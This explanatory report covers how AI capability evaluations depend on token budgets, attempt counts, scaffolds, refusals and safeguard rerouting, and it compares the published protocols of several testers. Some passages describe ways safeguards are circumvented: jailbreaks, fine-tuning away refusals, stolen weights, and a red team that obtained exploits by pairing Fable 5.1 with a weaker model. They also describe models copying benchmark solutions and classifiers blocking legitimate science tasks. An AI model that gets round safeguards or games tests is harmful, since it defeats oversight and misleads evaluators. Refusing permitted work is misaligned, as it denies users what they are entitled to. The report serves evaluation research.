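The curves can never fall, because a correct answer counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, scores dropped on most tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse, and there was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro. The curves show what a model can find within a budget, and a user who takes its final answer may get a worse result.

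McFadyen and colleagues count a model's score as still rising at the token limit if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rose at a rate of at least 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. This is a low bar, since it requires a gain of only 0.3 points over that doubling. By this measure, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench and all ten on the capture-the-flag challenges, while every model had levelled off on HealthBench.

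### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The study estimates a typical published budget for each of the five main tests and measures how much the average score rises between that budget and the study's own limit. The figures after the ± sign show how widely the gains varied.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
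| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

On the first two tests, the spread is almost as large as the gain, so some models gained far more than 12 points and others very little. The FrontierMath result is also uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about one and a half problems. The problems are public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

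The small gains on the two software tests depend on where the measurement starts. When the typical budget was a range, McFadyen and colleagues measured from the top of it. For Terminal-Bench, the top corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, but each task has its own limit and the median is 15 minutes. The gain of 1.3 points therefore applies to a tester who already gives every task about as much time as the longest limit allows. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a shorter account of the research, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports that increasing the budget to 10 million raised performance on the two tests by about 25%, without specifying whether this means percentage points. Either way, a tester who uses the short limits may substantially underestimate what a model can do.

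The study gives no typical budget for the hacking tests, but AISI had already examined them with the security company Irregular. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, so each further gain of that size costs about twice as much as the last.

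Even with the limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, running each of the 71 capture-the-flag challenges five times would cost about $3,550 per model.

AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish anything, falls as more attempts succeed, and rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for someone who wants to solve tasks cheaply. It seems less suitable for measuring the most a model can do, since the model may solve the hardest tasks only at budgets where the cost per success is already rising.

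A fixed token budget lowers scores most on long tasks. For each of 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI compared the successful run that used the fewest tokens with the time a skilled person would need. The number of tokens required was proportional to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

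More tokens help only if the model can use them productively. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that gains are larger where a model can search, revise and check its own work, as it can when it runs code. HealthBench gives a model little opportunity to do this, which could explain why scores stayed flat as the token budget grew, but a noisy grader or an unsuitable scaffold could also explain it.

A model can also get stuck on a poor plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tracked agents trying to improve another model through further training. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, they made about 90% of their progress in the first half of their token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tests, their scores levelled off because the agents kept refining their initial strategy when they needed a different one.

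A different scaffold might have pushed those agents to start again. The same caution applies to the AISI study, which used one simple scaffold and did not tailor it to each test. A flat curve in that study shows only that more tokens did not raise the score with that scaffold. METR found that four times as many tokens barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon in Claude Code, but this result might also have been different with another scaffold.

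### Time and turn limits

Many testers limit minutes or turns instead of tokens, and these limits are hard to compare. To convert such limits to tokens, McFadyen and colleagues counted the tokens their own runs had used when they reached each published limit. Deng and colleagues' limit of 50 turns on SWE-Bench Pro came to about 473,000 tokens. The most generous published limit, 250 turns, came to about 16 million, which is about 34 times as many tokens for five times as many turns.

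Token use can grow faster than the number of turns because a model usually rereads the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds the same amount of text, the model reads n(n + 1)/2 times that amount over n turns, so doubling the turns almost quadruples the reading. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, raised its limit from 15 messages to 30 and then 50, and token use often grew faster than the limit.

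When two testers both report a turn limit, their budgets may differ much more than their turn limits do. The same time limit can also allow different amounts of work, since a model on fast hardware can do more in 15 minutes than the same model on a busy server.

Published sources often don't report these limits. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources, including system cards, launch posts and leaderboards, that describe how one of the seven tests was run. Of these, 69% gave no token budget, 77% no time limit and 93% no limit on turns. Some of the runs may have had no such limit, but a reader can't tell. The number of answers the model could submit was missing from 46% of the sources, and the number of runs per task from 56%.

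Published budgets also change over time. Epoch AI allowed 100,000 tokens per problem on the main part of FrontierMath when it tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, and 1 million when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro that November. Unless the older model is retested with the larger budget, part of the difference between two such scores comes from the tenfold increase.

### More answers, with and without feedback

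Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five main tests. The table compares the share of runs that were correct at the first submission with the share that were correct at any point. For HealthBench, a score above the median of 0.38 counts as correct.

| Test | Average gain in points | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 25.2 | 9.3 |
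| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 10.4 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

These gains overlap with those from larger budgets, so the two cannot be added together, because submitting more answers uses more tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly all of the benefit came within the usual budget. Accepting only one answer could lower the score there by about 14 points, while stopping at 16 million tokens has almost no effect.

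Feedback made a clear difference on Humanity's Last Exam and a smaller one on SWE-Bench Pro. On the other three tests, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. A model told that its answer is wrong can try again, and on Humanity's Last Exam it could submit many short answers in a row. Reaching 90% of the total gain took 12 or 13 submissions there, compared with three or four on SWE-Bench Pro. Even with the multiple-choice questions removed, some of the remaining questions may have few plausible answers, in which case part of the gain comes from guessing.

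Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on every test except Terminal-Bench ended because the model kept giving the same answer. On Terminal-Bench, about a third of runs ran out of tokens first, which fits the finding that scores on that test were still climbing at the limit. However, the rule for stopping repetitive runs relied on another model's judgement and may have been stricter on some tests than on others.

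Whether the scores with feedback are realistic depends on the kind of work. In a capture-the-flag contest, the organisers' server accepts or rejects each flag, and a real attacker can see whether a break-in has worked. A programmer can run tests, and software can check a formal proof. But there is no answer key for an unsolved question in chemistry, and a doctor who wants advice about a patient cannot submit 13 diagnoses and be told which is correct. A laboratory experiment can show that a suggestion was wrong, but it may take days and cost money.

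For Humanity's Last Exam, the runs without feedback are therefore closer to ordinary use. Their scores are still higher than ordinary use would give, because the grader picks the right answer from everything the model submitted. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues had a model choose the best answer instead of the grader, and on some tests it recovered much of the difference.

### Newer models and larger budgets

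Newer models usually reached higher scores at the largest budget, and on three of the tests they also gained more from each additional token. McFadyen and colleagues measured how closely the steepness of a model's curve tracked its release date, on a scale where 1 means that every newer model had a steeper curve than every older one and 0 means no relationship. The result was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag challenges and 0.60 on both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. On Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, it was between −0.07 and 0.20, which indicates little or no relationship. Every figure except the 0.94 is based on only six models.

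Most of the improvement came from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. In four of the six tests in this analysis, newer models also used fewer tokens on the tasks they solved. The exceptions were FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam.

This affects any comparison at a single budget. For example, if an old model and a new one both score 30% with 1 million tokens, but the old one scores 35% and the new one 60% with 20 million, a tester who stops at 1 million would report no progress. A developer could also overstate progress by running its new model with 20 million tokens and copying the old model's score from a run with 1 million. It would then report a gain of 30 points, 5 of which come from the larger budget.

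AISI's estimates of hacking ability depend heavily on the token budget. Its time horizon requires a model to succeed 80% of the time, compared with 50% for METR's. According to AISI, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, a difference that would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

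The 14-hour estimate is less reliable than the others because it exceeds the length of any task the models attempted. The longest task in AISI's set would take a person 12 hours. AISI also reports that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens. The tasks now limit those two models' measured performance more than the token budget does, so AISI would need longer tasks to measure what extra tokens add.

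The Last Ones shows a similar change. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers models up to February 2026, found that performance rose with the token budget without levelling off. In the later data, Mythos Preview levelled off within 100 million tokens, after completing most of the attack. The much weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, probably because the remaining steps were too hard for it.

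On Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, newer models tended to benefit less than older ones from submitting several answers, because they more often got the first one right. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test.

### One long run or several short ones

A tester with a budget of 10 million tokens can use them all in one run or divide them among ten runs of 1 million each. Researchers call the first approach serial and the second parallel. A long run lets the model build on earlier work and correct its mistakes. Separate runs let it start over, which helps if it tends to commit early to a bad idea.

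McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by rescoring their existing runs. A task counted as solved if any run solved it within that run's share of the tokens, so the result for ten runs is a pass@10.

| Test | One run with the full budget | Ten runs with a tenth each | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
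| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

Splitting the token budget into ten short runs helped a lot on the two question-and-answer tests. On the other three, a model needs many tokens to make progress, so ten short runs beat one long run only near the largest budgets tested. Splitting helped the newest models even less, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

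HealthBench scores seemed insensitive to compute when the extra tokens went into longer runs, but they rose 28 points when the tokens were split across separate attempts. Some of that gain comes from random grading errors. McFadyen and colleagues rescored a sample with two stronger models and found that the original grader's marks were noisy but not too generous on average. They argue that the noise cancels out, which is true of an average score. But pass@10 keeps the best of ten results, so errors that raise a mark are more likely to count than errors that lower it. This is hardly a concern on Humanity's Last Exam, where the grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

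*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) studies the same trade-off by comparing each agent with itself at different budgets. It uses a chess-style rating, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If an agent makes ten times as many independent attempts, the best attempt overall is ten times as likely to come from the larger group as from the smaller one, so the rating rises by exactly 400 points. At small budgets, several of the four agents gained more than this from longer runs, but at the largest budgets, all four gained less on average across the tests. Once the gain from longer runs falls below this level, a tester gets more from new attempts than from extending old ones.

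When a model makes several attempts at a problem but can submit only one, the score also depends on how that one is chosen. *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make ten attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified. At least one attempt was right for 69.8% of the problems, while picking an attempt at random would have scored 45.8%. The best selection method had the model write its own tests, kept the three attempts that passed the most, and then let the model run further tests to choose among them. It scored 57.4%, about halfway between random and perfect choice. The whole run cost about $2,300, or less than $5 per problem.

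### Launch scores with parallel attempts

Developers sometimes publish both a single-attempt score and a score that uses more compute. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified as an average over ten single attempts, and 82.0% with what it called high compute. For the higher score, it generated several attempts at each problem, discarded those that broke the tests visible in the repository, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The 4.8-point gain equals 24 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Anthropic did not state how many attempts it made per problem, so outsiders cannot calculate how much more compute the higher score required.

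Even the lower score involved some elicitation. Anthropic prompted the model to use its tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times, and to write its own tests before starting.

*Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Muse Spark, Meta's April 2026 model, scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam in "contemplating" mode, in which several agents reason in parallel and work together on an answer. Meta chose this design for speed, since ten agents thinking at the same time answer sooner than one agent thinking ten times as long. This score is 18 points above the score from an outside tester that *Life After Llama* gives for the ordinary mode, but the two testers may also have given the model different tools.

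Meta's own figures for tests of biological knowledge show much smaller differences. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), from June, lists both versions:

| Test | Muse Spark | With parallel agents |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 49.7% | 51.9% |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 55.7% | 60.9% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 54.4% | 52.0% |
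| ProtocolQA (finding errors in lab instructions) | 87.3% | 93.7% |

Three scores rose and one fell. The change on the virology test is small enough to be chance. ProtocolQA lets a model decline to answer and counts only the questions it attempts, so a model could score higher just by being more cautious. Meta tested the parallel version inside its public product, and the product's instructions and safeguards could also have affected the scores. The safeguards probably had little direct effect on the first three tests, since the model refused at most about 2% of the questions and Meta left refusals out of the scores.

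Meta ran a more controlled experiment on hacking. It set budgets of $10 to $500 per challenge for some of its hardest capture-the-flag challenges. At every budget, repeated independent attempts with plain Muse Spark succeeded more often than a scaffold that imitated the contemplating mode. This is probably because a flag is easy to check, so there is little to gain from spending money to combine several agents' ideas. Combining them may be worth the expense on Humanity's Last Exam, where the model gets no signal that an answer is right.

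Meta concludes that its earlier hacking results for Muse Spark are a conservative upper bound on what the parallel version could do with hacking tools. The experiment supports this only for results that also allow repeated attempts. The Cybench score Meta cites, 65.4%, measures success on a single attempt (pass@1), but an attacker with $500 to spend on a target would try more than once.

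## Testing with and without refusals: helpful-only model variants

Extra tokens and attempts do little to raise the score of a model that refuses the task. Developers train their public models to refuse some requests, such as those for help growing a dangerous virus, and tests of dangerous capabilities consist of similar requests. If grading checks only for the right answer, a refusal scores zero, just as a mistake does. A model that could answer every question correctly but refuses a quarter of them therefore scores 75%.

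Refusals can also hide a skill completely. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused, so the test showed nothing about its ability. The helpful-only version took part and fell well short of what such a campaign would require. The helpful-only version of the newer Mythos 5.1 scored in a range Anthropic associates with its second tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic calls that result inconclusive because the test now seems too easy and the targets were simulated people. Still, a tester who had seen only refusals would have had no reason to investigate the risk.

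### Three versions of one model

Reports can blur three versions of a model:

- **Helpful-only model:** it has no refusal training, or the developer has trained the refusals away again.
- **Released model without outside safeguards:** it still refuses some requests by itself, but the developer has switched off the classifiers, separate programs that scan requests and replies and block some of them.
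- **Released product:** it has both the refusal training and the classifiers, as customers get it.

Anthropic's September card describes the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 inconsistently. One passage says the model has "no safeguards" and reflects its underlying capabilities, while another says it has more permissive safeguards than Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. It is therefore closer to a released model with some classifiers turned off than to a helpful-only model, which Anthropic tests separately.

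A developer can make a helpful-only model by leaving out the refusal training or by training the model further to comply. It can also switch off classifiers without changing the model. Outsiders without the weights can do none of this and mostly have to reword their prompts, as Zhang and colleagues did for Cybench.

The released product is not always the least willing of the three to help with something harmful. The classifiers on Fable 5.1 pass many of the requests they flag to an older model. Anthropic reports that the older models answer some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused, in a passage from the card quoted by the blogger paddo in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026).

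### Which version developers test

For models from 2024 and early 2025, most developers reported tests either before or after adding safeguards, but not both. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared the reports for FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without defining the term, and published no results for the protected versions. Google published results only for the protected version of Gemini 1.5. Alibaba published only basic tests of the protected Qwen-2.5, Meta wrote one vague sentence about Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1.

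Anthropic later tested many more versions. For Claude Opus 4.6, it tested several safety-trained snapshots (copies of the model saved at different points in training), several helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate, and ran agent tasks several times on each. Testing more snapshots makes it less likely that evaluators will miss an ability because one snapshot was saved at a bad time. It also makes a high score by chance more likely, so readers need to know whether a published figure is the highest, average or last score.

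Anthropic tests the final snapshot of each September 2026 model by default, but the helpful-only scores in the biology chapter are an exception. It tests Mythos 5.1 to measure what the model can do, and Fable 5.1 to measure the capabilities available to the public.

The launch table for the November models mixes versions within a single row. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, scores come from runs with safeguards on unless the table notes otherwise. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, the table gives 76.3% for Mythos 5.2, 67.6% for Opus 5.5 "without safeguards" and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. A note adds that each developer's score comes from different tasks. Passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) show that Anthropic also used Mythos 5.2 in a biology exercise with teams of human experts.

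OpenAI chose which version of GPT-6 Astra to test according to the type of risk. To measure whether Astra could help a novice make a known biological weapon, it ran the ordinary model and corrected the scores for refusals. For harder tests of whether a model could help an expert design something new, it also ran a helpful-only version, because it had trained Astra to refuse many requests of that kind. For one of these tests, about a protein called SHP2, OpenAI says it reports the higher of the two results.

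The other developers disclose less about this choice. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports all results from a near-final version of the release, which xAI trains to refuse requests for help with biological or cyber weapons. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses dangerous capabilities and resistance to misuse in separate sections. Separating them is useful only if refusals don't lower the capability scores. Meta tested Muse Spark's parallel version as the released product.

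Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its danger levels for models "without additional mitigations". This implies that Google should test models without safeguards, but it doesn't establish which version Google tested.

The Future of Life Institute recorded in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had run their final biology tests on the same model version that they released. The same entry also lists helpful-only variants for Anthropic, so "the same version" may refer only to the stage of training and not to how readily the model refuses.

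### Scores with and without refusals

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra contains some of the clearest public figures on what refusals do to a score. For four biology tests, it gives the ordinary score and a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. If a model answers a share c of the questions correctly and refuses a share r, there are three ways to score it:

- Refusals count as wrong: c
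- Refusals are left out: c / (1 − r)
- Refusals count as right: c + r

The middle column below is inferred from OpenAI's two published scores, assuming refused questions earned no credit. The thresholds are based on human experts' performance.

| Test | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
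| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Refusals lowered Astra's scores by 4 to 27 points, depending on the test and assuming that it would have answered the refused questions correctly. They affect whether Astra reaches the threshold only on the tacit-knowledge test, which covers things that people usually learn by working in a laboratory. Astra's scores on the 60 questions in that test correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 mistakes. It would have had to answer 10 of the 16 refused questions correctly to reach the threshold, and it got 38 of the 44 others right. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra exceeds the threshold is therefore plausible even without assuming that it knew all 16 answers.

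Counting refusals as correct is flawed because a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI notes that Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes the largest jumps in the reported scores mostly to safety training. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the card, also treats the jumps as probable artefacts. The adjusted score is useful as a cautious upper bound on these questions, but it can be badly wrong as a measure of progress between models, because a developer can raise it by making its model refuse more often.

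SecureBio, which tested Astra for OpenAI before release, excludes refused questions from its scores. With the classifiers off, SecureBio measured a score of 57.8% on VCT, about 2 points below the figure calculated from OpenAI's results. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size on 322 questions. Excluding refusals assumes that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on those it answered, which may be wrong because a model doesn't refuse at random.

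The choice of method can also affect which model appears to be ahead. Anthropic reported 58% on VCT for Mythos 5.1. Astra's score is 2 points lower than that if refusals count as wrong and 5 points higher if they count as right. The two companies may also have used different question versions and settings, so neither comparison establishes which model has more virology knowledge.

A helpful-only model makes such guesses unnecessary, because it attempts nearly everything. It doesn't always score higher, though. OpenAI published results for both versions of Astra on three tests of biological prediction:

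| Test | Ordinary Astra | Helpful-only Astra | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of mutations on the protein SHP2 (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of coronaviruses into cells (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and worse on the SHP2 test. OpenAI gives no reason, and differences this small may be due to chance. Alternatively, the helpful-only version may have had less training overall. If a developer splits it off from the main model early, the public version may later gain skills that the helpful-only version lacks. The training that removes refusals might also slightly damage other abilities. A helpful-only score is therefore not necessarily the highest a model can reach, and OpenAI's decision to report the higher SHP2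 result makes sense for a risk assessment.

Neither version came near a threshold, so the choice of version did not affect OpenAI's conclusion. Developers rarely publish scores for two variants on the same test, so it is hard to say how typical this is. These three tests also require predictions from laboratory data, and ordinary Astra may have refused few of the questions. The gap could be much larger on questions that sound more dangerous.

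### What outside testers reach

Many outside testers can test only the released product, but some get other versions. SecureBio received a pre-release version and a helpful-only version of Astra, and Anthropic gives some external evaluators versions with refusal training, without it, or both.

This became a bigger problem in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, customers could choose whether requests flagged by Anthropic's classifiers were refused or sent to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. When outside testers score Fable 5 on sensitive tasks, some of the answers may therefore come from Opus 4.8.

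Suppose Fable would solve 80% of the tasks on some test, the weaker model would solve 50%, and the classifiers flag 30% of the tasks at random. If flagged tasks are rerouted to the weaker model, the tester measures 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50, or 71%. If they are refused, the tester measures 0.7 × 80, or 56%. Both scores are for the same product, and both are well below the 80% that Fable can solve.

In July, users suspected that Fable 5 had become less capable after Anthropic had to withdraw it for a time. paddo reports that a rerun by the benchmarking firm BridgeBench indicated that the model's weights were the same, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

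In a direct comparison Anthropic has since published, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its cybersecurity safeguards intervened. Each score has a standard error of up to 2 points, so chance may account for part of the gap. If the safeguards caused all of it, they must have interrupted at least 5% of the runs, because an interrupted run can lose at most one full mark.

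The benchmark's tasks involve subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and graphics chip performance, so paddo thinks the safeguards were triggered by work they were never meant to block. paddo also assumes that Opus 4.8 took over the interrupted tasks and did worse on them. On two other tests, OSWorld and AutomationBench, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero whenever a safeguard intervened. This stricter rule understates the results for a customer who receives a usable answer from Opus 4.8.

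Rerouting is far more common when requests look like attacks. Anthropic kept the public safeguards on when it tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in a file or web page to hijack the model. In one coding test built by the security company Gray Swan, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. In a test with a stronger attacker, weaker models answered 64% of the requests, and attacks succeeded only on those, never on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. These tests measure resistance to attacks, not dangerous skills, but they show that a result reported for Fable may come mostly from other models.

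The share of rerouted requests can also change while the model stays the same. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August but continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology. The same general biology test could therefore give a lower score in July than in September, while scores on a virology test might change little. By November, Anthropic was sending flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

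The effect can be small on work outside these fields. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. An outside tester can record which model answered each request and report the rerouted tasks separately. This would show how much of the score came from the weaker model, but not how the stronger model would have done on those tasks.

### Which version matters for risk

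For some risks, the relevant score is that of the product, including its refusals and classifiers. If these safeguards reliably stop a person with an ordinary account and no special skills from getting help, what the model knows makes little practical difference. Some companies' risk levels reflect this view. For example, Microsoft's lowest level for chemical and biological weapons, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), includes a model that does not respond to requests about these weapons.

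Bowen and colleagues reply that safeguards can fail. Users may get around them with jailbreak prompts or undo the refusal training through fine-tuning, and somebody may steal the weights. A thief can run the model on other computers without the classifiers and train away its refusals. Eleven of the twelve company policies that METR compared include measures to protect the weights. The level of protection should depend on what a thief could do with the weights, which a product's score doesn't measure.

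Testing a model with its safeguards on can also lead to circular reasoning. If the developer concludes from a low score that strong safeguards are unnecessary, it may remove the safeguards that kept the score low.

A helpful-only test cannot measure how likely safeguards are to fail. Trajectory Labs, an outside team, spent 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to get a working software exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and failed, according to paddo, but it obtained four exploits by adding a second, weaker model. The safeguards made an attack harder, but a score of zero for Fable alone would have understated what a determined user could achieve.

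Bowen and colleagues therefore want developers to report results both with and without safeguards. They illustrated this with four models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they asked harmless-sounding chemistry questions instead, then rewrote these as dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70–75% of the harmless versions right, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. If the researchers had tested only dangerous requests, o1 would have looked much less knowledgeable than GPT-4o. Testing only knowledge would not have shown that GPT-4o was much easier to misuse.

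Someone who stole a model's weights could remove its refusals and also train it for a specific harmful task. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, argues that developers should build and test such specialised versions themselves. When it was published, only OpenAI had committed to doing so, and the author found limited evidence that it had followed through. OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra card that further fine-tuning could bring out abilities its tests did not show. Even an accurate helpful-only score may therefore understate what a thief could get the model to do.

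## Independent runs that hold settings fixed across developers

The scores of rival models in a launch table often come from different testers. An independent organisation can instead run every model itself with the same scaffold and limits, which leaves fewer explanations for a gap between two models' scores. Several organisations do this regularly, mostly with programming tests.

### Four common protocols

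Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), Artificial Analysis and the benchmarking company Vals AI publish their protocols. The table shows one programming test from each.

| Tester | Test and number of tasks | Scaffold | Tools | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | SWE-bench Verified, 484 | Its own simple loop | Command line, text editor, patch tool | 2 million new and 20 million cached tokens |
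| Vals AI | SWE-bench Verified, 500 | mini-SWE-agent | Command line | Longest output the provider allows |
| CAIS | SWE-Bench Pro, 731 | Terminus-2 | Command line | 100 minutes |
| Artificial Analysis | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 66 | mini-SWE-agent | Command line | 500 steps, plus the test's own time limits |

Vals AI says on its SWE-bench page that it gives models only a command line so that the result depends on the model and not on the scaffold. It uses each provider's default configuration except for the output limit. It acknowledges that someone could build a better scaffold for a given model, but prefers to use the same setup for all models.

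Epoch AI's scaffold gives models a little more help. According to its SWE-bench page, the text editor follows Anthropic's format and the patch tool follows OpenAI's, because many developers have adopted these formats. Newer OpenAI models get OpenAI's own versions of some tools, so the scaffold still varies somewhat by developer. After every turn, the scaffold shows the model how many tokens it has left. The prompt also includes a warning not to change the tests, since a sensible change, such as renaming a function, could make a correct solution fail the hidden tests.

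Since the upgrade of February 2026, Epoch AI has left all earlier results out of its main chart.

CAIS gives each run eight processors and 16 GB of memory. It protects its own version of the dataset against copied solutions, but warns that the official version in the same testing software may still lack these protections. Another tester using the same scaffold with the official version could therefore get higher scores because the models copied more solutions.

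Artificial Analysis runs each Terminal-Bench task three times and averages the results into a pass@1 score, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Across its tests, it uses a temperature of 0.6 for reasoning models unless the developer recommends another. Its Terminal-Bench scaffold never summarises earlier text, so the model rereads the full transcript at each step. This could disadvantage models with smaller context windows.

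Vals AI stopped running new models on SWE-bench Verified because the best ones had almost reached the maximum. Its last results date from 1 September 2026:

| Model | Developer | Score | Cost per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 97.0% | $1.29 | 1.09 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 96.4% | $0.10 | 0.76 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 96.2% | $1.15 | 0.51 million |
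| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 95.6% | $0.78 | 0.97 million |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | 86.6% | $0.55 | 2.38 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 80.0% | $2.19 | 5.92 million |

The top four are within seven problems of each other, and some models have partly memorised the test's solutions. The top scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 are further from the maximum. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* puts Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. The gap between first and third is about two tasks, so another run could easily reverse the order.

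CAIS's published comparison of scaffolds covers no models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has run nine models on the 40 hacking tasks in Zhang and colleagues' Cybench benchmark, but the newest of those models dates from February 2025.

### Three rankings on one test

Results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version with 89 tasks, show how much a common scaffold can change a comparison. The public Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists several models both in their developers' own agents and in Terminus 2, the benchmark team's scaffold. The table takes the developers' figures for GPT-5.5 from *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) and those for the Claude models from a capability table (2026), both compiled by the trade magazine R&D World.

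| Model | Developer's figure | Leaderboard, developer's own agent | Leaderboard, Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.0% | 83.4% | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.3% | 83.1% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 70.7% | 70.3% |

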